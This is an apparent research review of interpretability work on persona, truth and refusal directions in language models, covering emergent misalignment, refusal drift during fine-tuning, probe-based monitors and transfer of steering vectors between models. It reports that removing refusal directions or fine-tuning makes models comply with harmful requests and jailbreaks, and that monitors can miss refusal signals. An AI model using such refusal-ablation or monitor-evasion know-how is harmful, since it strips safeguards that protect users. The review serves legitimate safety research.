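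A latent's number in OpenAI's dictionary doesn't identify a matching latent in another model, so researchers have to repeat the search to look for a counterpart. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did so in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and being an assistant. Steering with individual latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

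This is the best evidence that persona latents recur outside GPT-4o. However, researchers derived the latents separately in each model, and the match between models depends on people giving similar names to latents in different dictionaries.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from named traits, such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination, instead of from misbehaving models. Its automated method averages a model's activations under system prompts that call for a trait, then subtracts the average under system prompts that call for its opposite. This requires no fine-tuning, so researchers can extract the vector first and then measure how far training moves a model along it.

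These shifts predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's traits, and steering could strengthen or weaken the traits. But Nadaf lists several limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledged. When they used the vectors to monitor a model's replies, much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it weakened when they controlled for prompt type. Negative traits also tended to rise together, so a shift along the "evil" vector doesn't show that evil in particular has increased.

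The vectors can also keep a trait from developing. Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that when they instead penalised movement along the vector during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

A toy example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activation along the evil direction starts at 0, and the model best imitates a set of evil replies when that activation is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning on those replies changes the weights until the activation reaches 3, and it stays there. If the researchers instead add 3 to the activation throughout training, the weights don't need to change to raise it. When they stop adding 3, the activation returns to 0.

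By the same reasoning, steering away from the trait during training should leave the model with more of it. If the researchers subtract 3, the weights have to supply 6, and all 6 remain once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reported a result like this in a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Nadaf, steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once.

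In a follow-up post, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserved refusal. They used the two models from that post, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and added Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning without steering raised the target traits to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the results at their strongest steering, along with the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded:

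| Model | Trait | Trait after steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

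Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of tests, so this side effect would not have shown up in capability scores alone. It was mostly welcome, but fine-tuning on the hallucination data had already weakened refusal badly, and the steering may only have prevented some of that damage. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, which differed between safety benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench figure ended where it began, while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

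Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that the hallucination vector overlaps with whatever controls refusal. The traits also responded very differently across models. Sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama but only to 76% in the larger Qwen. A team can easily repeat the extraction on a new model, but it has to test the vector's effects again.

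### The Assistant Axis

Emergent misalignment involves a few unpleasant characters of the many a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped a much wider range of characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for each model's default character, the helpful assistant, within that range.

The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the model's activations over the rest to get a vector for that role. They then applied principal component analysis to the role vectors, which finds the direction along which they vary most, then the next most, and so on.

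In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles that resemble an assistant. The models' vectors have different coordinates and can't be compared directly, so the researchers listed how closely each role's vector lined up with the first direction in each model, then correlated the lists. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

The agreement dropped quickly after that. On the second direction, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with each of them was below 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama fell to 0.56, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs. So the models share the main distinction between characters, but the finer distinctions may be specific to a model family.

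Part of the similarity could come from the text itself, since a bard and a consultant write differently in any model. Steering gives better evidence that the direction affects behavior. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average across the roles. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, for instance, invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to follow them.

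The axis measures how far a persona is from the assistant, not how malicious it is. The *angel* and *demon* personas are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful replies.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model in character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only if its projection onto the axis falls below a minimum τ:

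h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and restores the projection to 2. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. They picked the layers and the threshold by trying many settings on these same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

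The axis seems to exist before post-training turns the model into an assistant. When the researchers ran Gemma's role-play replies through its base model and repeated the analysis, the main directions were nearly identical. This similarity could again come from the text, because both models processed the same replies. The researchers also added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base models while these completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the assistant from helpful human characters that the base model could already portray.

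All three models are dense, and Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the finding may not extend to mixture-of-experts or reasoning models.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also compares models this way, by measuring the angles between seven trait directions within each model. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility tended to point one way, and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence another. The pattern appeared in every architecture, most clearly in Gemma and least clearly in Qwen. These comparisons show that character traits are arranged similarly across models, but not that a vector from one model would work in another. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests this by mapping misalignment directions between four small models from different families.

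### Do personas explain the misalignment?

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more probable coming from a malicious character, so strengthening that character is an efficient way to fit training examples that contain bad advice. The model then also picks up the character's opinions about dictators and ways to get rich. This would explain why the effect of training GPT-4o on insecure code depended on the code's stated purpose, since someone who writes flawed code for a security course need not be malicious. It also fits the reasoning of the o3-mini models, which sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. Vetter and colleagues traced their persona latents to pretraining text and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

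The hardest claim to establish is that the persona existed before the fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues' direction can't show this because they derived it from models that were already misaligned. Nadaf therefore extracted a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the fine-tuning. He had the model process identical replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and derived the subspace from the differences between the activations.

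Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding this subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing it only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so it seems to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it.

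These results are striking, but the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice itself. The intervention may have stopped it from representing any reckless character, or from learning the task at all. Either would make the absence of broad misalignment less surprising. The work is also by one independent researcher, on a single model.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation and argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training examples to similar prompts. To test this, they used the base model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training example. They then fine-tuned the model and used another model to rate how evil its replies were. Replies to prompts closer to the training average tended to be rated more evil. The average rank correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73 across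 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

Misalignment also spread unevenly in other studies. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could also predict alignment scores from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly did so in many subjects, but a model trained to give bad critiques tutored much less badly.

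A uniformly evil persona wouldn't produce these patterns, but a persona could vary in strength if prompts that resemble the training examples evoke it more strongly. Li and colleagues respond that models *told* to be evil show no such dependence on distance. Their average correlation for an evil system prompt is close to zero (−0.08), but the models differ widely. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and the fine-tuned Olmo model had nearly the same correlation (−0.65). This test therefore doesn't rule personas out, because in at least one model a prompted persona depends on distance just as emergent misalignment does.

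Distance and personas may also explain different things, since distance helps to predict which prompts will draw bad replies, and the steering experiments show what changes inside the model when they do. The real conflict is over the code datasets, where a single evil persona should have produced similar directions but didn't. GPT-4o's group of latents could explain this, because training on code may strengthen different characters from training on advice. The insecure-code copy did have the most unusual mixture of active latents in Wang and colleagues' study, but nobody has yet shown that this accounts for the perpendicular directions in Olmo and Qwen.

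Two other explanations of emergent misalignment don't involve personas. Nadaf describes one by Wyse and colleagues (2025), who attribute it to the model following instructions more readily and perceiving hostile intent in the prompt. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest that when training strengthens one feature, it also strengthens features with nearby directions, and that features end up close together because they occurred together in pretraining text. This second explanation is still an intuition without direct measurements. If either it or the persona explanation is right, models trained on similar text should end up with similar misalignment directions, so finding such directions in more models can't show which of the two is correct.

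## What happens to a direction when the same model is trained further?

A truth direction usually survives the training that turns a base model into a chat model, and the base model's vector works about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. Researchers usually have to find the refusal direction again after this training. Fine-tuning a chat model also moves its refusal direction, mostly in the first pass through the data. In some reasoning models, the refusal signal drops sharply just before the answer. The models compared in this section share starting weights, so researchers can reuse a vector without first aligning two sets of coordinates.

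### Truth directions from base model to chat model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It includes a second model trained from the Llama base, Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose post-training used only example replies. Meta's Instruct version also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

They computed truth directions as differences in means, using layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The statements covered six topics, and each test used a direction from five of them on the sixth. The directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity with one another. The table shows what happened when the researchers used the base model's direction in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, first as a probe and then for steering, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal of the model's true-or-false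 answer:

| Topic | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

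The old direction lost at most 2.3 points of accuracy, and it steered slightly better than the new one on five of six topics. Results for Mistral were similar. Varying the steering strength from 1 to 10 times the original vector didn't change the conclusion.

The base model's probe classified the city statements correctly 81% of the time in the base model and 96% of the time in the Instruct model. Post-training seems to have separated true from false statements more cleanly along a direction that already existed.

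The results for Llama-2 13B are less reassuring. On scientific facts, the Instruct model's own probe was right 79.0% of the time and the base model's probe only 62.8%. Du, Li and colleagues count this model as confirming their conclusion, and it does on most topics. But the scientific facts are the most varied set of statements, so they are probably closer to the statements a monitor would check in use than statements about which country a city is in.

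These tests also use short statements with an obvious right answer. They don't show that a base model's truth direction would detect lies from a chat model trained to lie, and Cooney and colleagues' detectors did much worse on such lies.

### Old facts still work, but new ones don't work in the base model

Besides the truth direction, Du, Li and colleagues compared where base and Instruct models keep factual information. They mapped these locations by repeating Marks and Tegmark's test, which copies activations from a true statement into a false one. The base and Instruct maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, in both Llama and Mistral. The researchers set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which probably raises the correlations, but the strongest locations clearly match.

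When they then copied activations from the base model into the post-trained model, the activations almost always had the intended effect. Copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently leaves the model able to use its old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

So directly reusing a vector can work from one model to another but not in reverse, even when the two models have the same ancestry. If a chat model's vector works in its base model, that is little evidence that the base model's vector will work in the chat model. Someone updating a monitor needs to know whether the base model's vector still works after the further training.

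### Refusal directions from base model to chat model

The base model Llama-3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests before any post-training, so researchers can compute a refusal direction for it in the usual way. That direction had very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions from the two post-trained Llama models.

Du, Li and colleagues tested reuse on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". They removed each direction while the model processed harmful requests and added it while the model processed harmless ones:

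| Post-trained model | Intervention | Refusals without it | With the model's own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | remove | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| | add | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | remove | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| | add | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | remove | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | add | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | remove | 85% | 4% | 13% |
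| | add | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. The researchers conclude that refusal directions generally don't persist through further training, but their results for Qwen and Tulu fit this less well. Removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing Qwen's own direction did. Adding the base direction to Tulu made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% when the same direction was added to the base model.

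Removing the Tulu model's own refusal direction left it refusing 79% of harmful requests, yet removing that same direction from Llama Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%. The Tulu model must have some other mechanism for refusal, as in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The result also shows that a refusal direction can carry over, at least partly, between two models that different teams post-trained separately from the same base.

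Transfer from chat model to base model works better. Kissane and colleagues (2024) showed that a refusal direction from an Instruct model can be used in its base model, and Du, Li and colleagues extend that work.

### Why truth carries over better than refusal

The simplest explanation is that a base model already needs to represent truth, because this helps it predict text, whereas post-training largely creates the habit of refusing. Du, Li and colleagues favour this account. It can be made concrete with a toy model whose first number tracks whether a request is harmful and whose second tracks how close the model is to refusing. Suppose that the model refuses whenever the second number is above 2, both before and after post-training:

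| | Average on harmless requests | Average on harmful requests | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Chat model | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Post-training has trained the model to raise the second number when a request is harmful. Adding the base model's vector, (2, 0), to a harmless request in the chat model leaves the second number at 0, and the model doesn't refuse. Removing the first number from a harmful request leaves the second at 3, so the model still refuses. But adding the chat model's vector, (2, 3), to a harmless request in the base model causes a refusal. The base model could already produce refusals, since they occur in its training text, but harmful requests didn't reliably trigger them.

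On this account, the same procedure finds mostly harmfulness in the base model but a mixture of harmfulness and refusal in the chat model. This fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

Two results don't fit the toy model. The base model's vector made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, so the vector must contain something that can cause refusal. Llama Instruct also still refused 95% of the time after the harmfulness direction was removed from every layer. The removal should have lowered refusals if refusal in a chat model depends on first detecting harmfulness. Perhaps post-training moved the harmfulness direction too, or the model uses several directions to detect harmfulness and only one was removed.

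Some of the difference between truth and refusal may come from how the researchers measured them. They took truth directions from the same layer and the last token of the same statements in every Llama model. For refusal, they searched each model for its most effective vector, which came from the fourth token from the end in the Llama base model, the second from the end in the Tulu model and the last in the Instruct model. The prompt text around the request also differed, because base models have no official chat template. Vectors from different positions can differ even within one model. But in both Gemma models, the most effective refusal vector came from the same layer and the last token, and the base direction still failed, so position can't be the whole explanation.

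The type of post-training may also matter. Du, Li and colleagues suggest that DPO made Llama Instruct less inclined to refuse, which would explain why the base vector affected the Tulu model but not the Instruct model. This is hard to test with these two models because their training data also differed. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues (2024), which they cite, found that DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned many small adjustments that bypass them. A direction can therefore remain in a model after training but no longer affect its replies.

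In their work on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues compare persona directions in base and chat models and examine transfer from the chat model back to the base model, but they don't test whether a persona vector from a base model would steer the chat model.

### Drift while a chat model is fine-tuned

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own data usually wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction during such fine-tuning in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained small LoRA adapters for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, none of which contained harmful content.

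One study re-derived the refusal direction at several checkpoints and compared it with the original direction at every layer using cosine similarity. The direction moved away from the original throughout training, with the largest shift in the first epoch. In the Llama models the drift tended to grow with depth, while in Qwen it was largest in the middle layers. The layers near the output drifted strongly in all three models.

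The models also became much less safe. The researchers attacked them with plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and the average success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama-2, from 6% to 71% in Llama-3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Most of the increase came from the jailbreaks. The harmfulness of Llama-2's replies, scored from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.03 to 2.02 for plain requests from the AdvBench collection, but from 1.01 to 4.29 for one set of role-play jailbreaks.

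A falling cosine and rising compliance don't establish that the drift caused the harm. A model that has partly stopped refusing will have a smaller refusal component in its activations on harmful requests, so the difference in means will change direction even if the refusal mechanism hasn't moved. The procedure may also have picked a different direction from an unchanged cone of refusal directions. The study measures drift only by deriving the direction again after training, so it can't tell these cases apart.

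By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness monitor still worked after a small fine-tune against refusal. This suggests that fine-tuning can weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it while leaving the recognition mostly intact.

### Holding the refusal direction in place

To test whether drift was the cause, Du, Fan and colleagues tried to prevent it. They added a penalty to the training loss:

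loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ |r·x − r·x₀|,

where r is the original refusal direction at a given layer, scaled to length 1, x is the current activation for a token in a training reply, and x₀ is the activation that the original model had for the same token. The sum runs over all layers and all reply tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that r is (1, 0) and a token's original activation is (1.5, 2). If training moves the activation to (0.5, 4), the penalty is |0.5 − 1.5| = 1. The change in the second number adds no penalty, so the model can still use it to learn the task. The method constrains how far activations on the training text extend along the old refusal direction. It doesn't directly constrain the direction itself, but the hope is that the direction will then stay the same.

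With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty reduced drift and unsafe replies without harming the model's reasoning. With α at 1 or 2, the model became safer but learned the task less well. Because the drift was worst at the beginning, the researchers then applied the strong penalty only during a warm-up period and followed it with ordinary training. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. The table gives the average success rate of attacks, followed by accuracy on 500 reasoning problems:

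| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty during warm-up | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong penalty during warm-up, plus safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

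The models kept almost all of their gains in reasoning. Training took longer, because the Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen about sixteen, or roughly half as many with the safety examples. Keeping a light penalty after the warm-up had no consistent benefit, which supports the idea that early drift causes most of the damage.

The method also helped when the model was deliberately trained to be unsafe. The researchers added 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests to Llama-2's training data. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 15% of the time after fine-tuning with the warm-up penalty and safety examples. Reasoning accuracy was the same in both cases.

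This is useful engineering, but it's weaker evidence about the refusal direction than it first appears. The safety examples account for much of the improvement. On their own they cut Llama-2's figure from 61% to 35%, and in Llama-3 adding them produced the largest single improvement. A rival method called SWAT, which doesn't use the refusal direction, shifts early learning onto parts of the model that matter less for safety. It did better than the warm-up penalty in Llama-3 (31% against 38%, both without safety examples). Any method that limits how much the network changes at the start might preserve refusal. The researchers' comparisons don't include the same penalty applied along a random direction, which would show how much the result depends on choosing the right one.

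### Sparse autoencoders across post-training

Tracking one direction at a time can miss changes in others. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model tests many directions at once, because it will reconstruct the chat model's activations well only if most of the directions in use have not changed.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing a chat model's middle-layer activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them and measuring how much worse the model then predicted text. In Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base model's autoencoder did about as well as one trained on the chat model, except on the less than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. It also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where the weights of the base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount. So tools built on a base model don't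 always work on its chat version, and comparing the two sets of weights gives a quick first indication of whether they will.

However, an autoencoder could lose the refusal direction completely and still score well on average, because very little ordinary text involves refusing anything and it could still reconstruct nearly everything else.

### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the base and chat models at once to find what changed between them. Each latent has a single activation strength f for a given token but two vectors, one for reconstructing the base model's activation and one for reconstructing the chat model's. If both vectors are long, the models share the latent. If the base vector's length is close to zero, the latent appears to be new in the chat model.

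Early crosscoders found many latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training loss can produce this appearance when the base model has the concept too. To keep the number of active latents small, these crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which charges each latent

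λ · f · (length of base vector + length of chat vector).

The penalty shortens every vector and can reduce short ones to zero. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1, λ is 1, and the concept has a true length of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a true length b, training yields the length d that minimises (b − d)² + d, which is b − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The chat vector therefore has length 1.5 and the base vector has length 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same concept at a fifth of the strength.

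The penalty also does not favor shared latents. It is the same for one latent with two vectors as for two latents with one vector each, provided that the strengths and lengths are the same. Training can therefore split a shared concept into a "base" latent and a "chat" latent, and a researcher who counts latents will record one concept as lost and another as gained.

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of tokens. The rule doesn't favour short vectors, and splitting a concept in two takes up two places instead of one. The problem became much smaller, and the latents that still looked specific to the chat model were more often genuine. They included latents for false information and personal questions, and several related to refusal that respond to different triggers. Steering with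 them changed the model's behaviour.

This fits the difference between truth and refusal directions, since some refusal latents seem to come from post-training. As the false-information latent illustrates, an old truth direction can keep working while the model learns additional ways to represent falsehood. A monitor built on the base model would miss these additional representations.

### Reasoning models

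Reasoning training adds a long stretch of text between the request and the answer, so it matters more where a monitor reads the activations. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe for refusal and tracked its score through the reasoning of several partly safety-trained reasoning models. The score indicated refusal during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few positions, where a fixed set of tokens closes the reasoning section. The models then answered requests they should have declined.

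*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that the refusal signal weakens at the end mainly because certain attention heads suppress it. Attention heads are the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Most of the refusal directions in the preceding sections came from the last few tokens before the model's reply. In a reasoning model with this problem, a monitor that reads only those tokens would detect little sign of refusal, and a researcher might conclude that training had erased the direction, even though the signal would be detectable by reading all of the reasoning. The pattern also suggests that these models recognise harmful requests but fail to refuse them, which may be easier to fix than an inability to recognise harm. But the probe's score comes from models already trained to reason, so it doesn't show whether the original chat model's refusal vector would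 still work in them.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that how a model computes refusal depends on the training method as well as the safety data. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. A team that changes its training method should therefore expect to retest its refusal vector, even if it keeps the same safety data.

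*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, by Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, gives some indication of which methods change a model most. They trained one model on the same reasoning data with six losses and compared the changes to the weights. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or weight the examples by reward made nearly the same change, with cosines of at least 0.97. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method applied here to a fixed set of examples, added a component at right angles to that change but left the model in the same general region. DPO moved the weights in a quite different direction, and the similarity between the models' activations collapsed. DPO also gave the best results on maths problems.

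Nikolich and colleagues compared weights and overall activations, not refusal or truth directions, and a particular direction can survive a large overall change. If their result does extend to safety directions, vectors would be most likely to fail after DPO. However, the truth direction in Llama-3.1 8B carried over to an Instruct model whose training included DPO.

### Directions during pretraining

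Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout a model's training, which lets researchers see when a direction stops changing. Coordinates can rotate during pretraining, as they did in McCann's Pythia run, so a vector from an early checkpoint may fail on a later one even if the model still represents the property.

Exploratory measurements on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, suggest that harmfulness directions settle in stages. Directions from neighbouring checkpoints have high cosine similarity, as do directions from the same broad period (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, or post-training). Similarity is lower between periods, and one of the clearest breaks comes when supervised fine-tuning begins. Directions from the first 10,000 steps classify requests well during the rest of pretraining but much worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000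 onwards classify requests well both during pretraining and after post-training. When used to steer the final Instruct model, directions from late pretraining have a modest effect on refusal, while those from any post-training stage have a much stronger effect.

Accuracy is misleading in these early checkpoints because harmful and harmless requests use different words. The harmfulness direction has an AUC of about 0.9 even near random initialisation, but this falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the test prompts express the same requests in different vocabulary. As one would expect, the AUC of a truth direction from statements about cities starts low and climbs gradually through pretraining, similar to the slow emergence of truth in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers. The AUC then becomes unstable around post-training before returning to near its maximum. These results cover one model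 at one layer and have not been peer reviewed, so the exact step counts shouldn't be given much weight.

### Results by direction and type of training

| Direction | Type of training | Re-derivation | Direct reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | base to chat (Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B) | Works; high cosine with the old direction in Llama | Works for reading and steering |
| Truth | base to chat (Llama-2 13B) | Works | Works on most topics; loses 16 points on scientific facts |
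| Refusal | base to chat (Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B) | Works; very low cosine with the old direction in Llama | Almost no effect |
| Refusal | base to chat (Qwen1.5 0.5B) | Works | Removing it works; adding it has a weaker effect |
| Refusal | fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data | Direction drifts, most in the first epoch | Not tested by Du, Fan and colleagues |
| Refusal | reasoning training | A new probe finds the signal until the last few reasoning tokens | Not established by the probe results |
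| Harmfulness | late pretraining to chat (Olmo 3 7B) | Works; cosine falls at the start of post-training | Works for reading; modest effect when steering |
| Assistant Axis | base to chat | Nearly the same main directions in Gemma | Chat vector works in base models; the reverse is not established |

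## Can a steering vector made on one model be used on another?

A steering vector made on one model often works on another once a researcher has converted it to the second model's coordinates. Researchers have moved vectors for refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction by humans) between open models this way, sometimes with nearly the same effect as a vector derived in the second model. But success varies a lot between concepts, and some of the closest matches come from an experiment whose design made them almost inevitable. Nearly all the tests used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and many paired two sizes from one model family.

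### How to convert a vector

Mapped transfer has four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record each model's activations at one layer, usually at a similar relative depth.
2. Fit a matrix M and an offset p that predict the second model's activations from the first's, by minimising Σ‖Maᵢ + p − bᵢ‖².
3. Multiply the steering vector by M.
4. Add the result to the second model's activations, and compare the change in behaviour with the effect of a "native" vector derived in that model.

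Suppose the first model is model A from earlier sections, whose activations average (2, 1) on true statements and (0, 1) on false ones, and the second model's activations have three numbers each. If the fit maps (x, y) to (y, 0.6x, 0.8x + 1), the averages become (1, 1.2, 2.6) and (1, 0, 1). Their difference is (0, 1.2, 1.6), which is model A's vector (2, 0) multiplied by M.

The offset, (0, 0, 1), cancels in the subtraction, so researchers should leave it out of step 3. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. The formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes it, which would add the same offset to every converted vector, whatever the concept.

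Using an old probe on a new model requires a map in the opposite direction, from the new model's activations to the old model's coordinates. The probe then scores the converted activations.

### From small models to larger ones

Bello and colleagues propose that a matrix and an offset are enough to relate two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They tested this by moving vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. To fit each matrix and offset, they ran 10 million tokens through both models, and training took about 200 minutes on one Grace Hopper chip. For the chat models, one-third of the text was chat data.

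For refusal, they derived a vector in the 2B chat model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, converted it for the 9B model, and steered that model with it at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was harmless. They report that the converted vector had the same effect as one derived in the 9B model itself. But each figure averages only 15 replies, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

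They also tested 13 other traits and attitudes with two-option questions, measuring how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer. The average correlation between its preferences under converted and native vectors ranged from 0.73 for short-sighted choices to 0.98 for believing that no human is watching. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model prefers some answers much more strongly than others even without steering. Two vectors that both did nothing would therefore give a correlation of exactly 1.

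Another of their results doesn't support the hypothesis at all. They took a sparse autoencoder dictionary of 16,384 latents for each model and fitted a matrix to predict each vector in the 2B dictionary from the vector with the same number in the 9B dictionary. The total error was about 114, which they took as strong evidence of a linear relationship. But if each dictionary vector has length 1, as is usual, the total before fitting is √16,384 = 128. A matrix with 3,584 inputs can fit 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variation in unrelated vectors, which leaves an error of about 113. The fit is therefore no better than chance, as one would expect, because the numbering of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. The random matrices they used for comparison gave larger errors, but that may only be because those matrices had larger entries.

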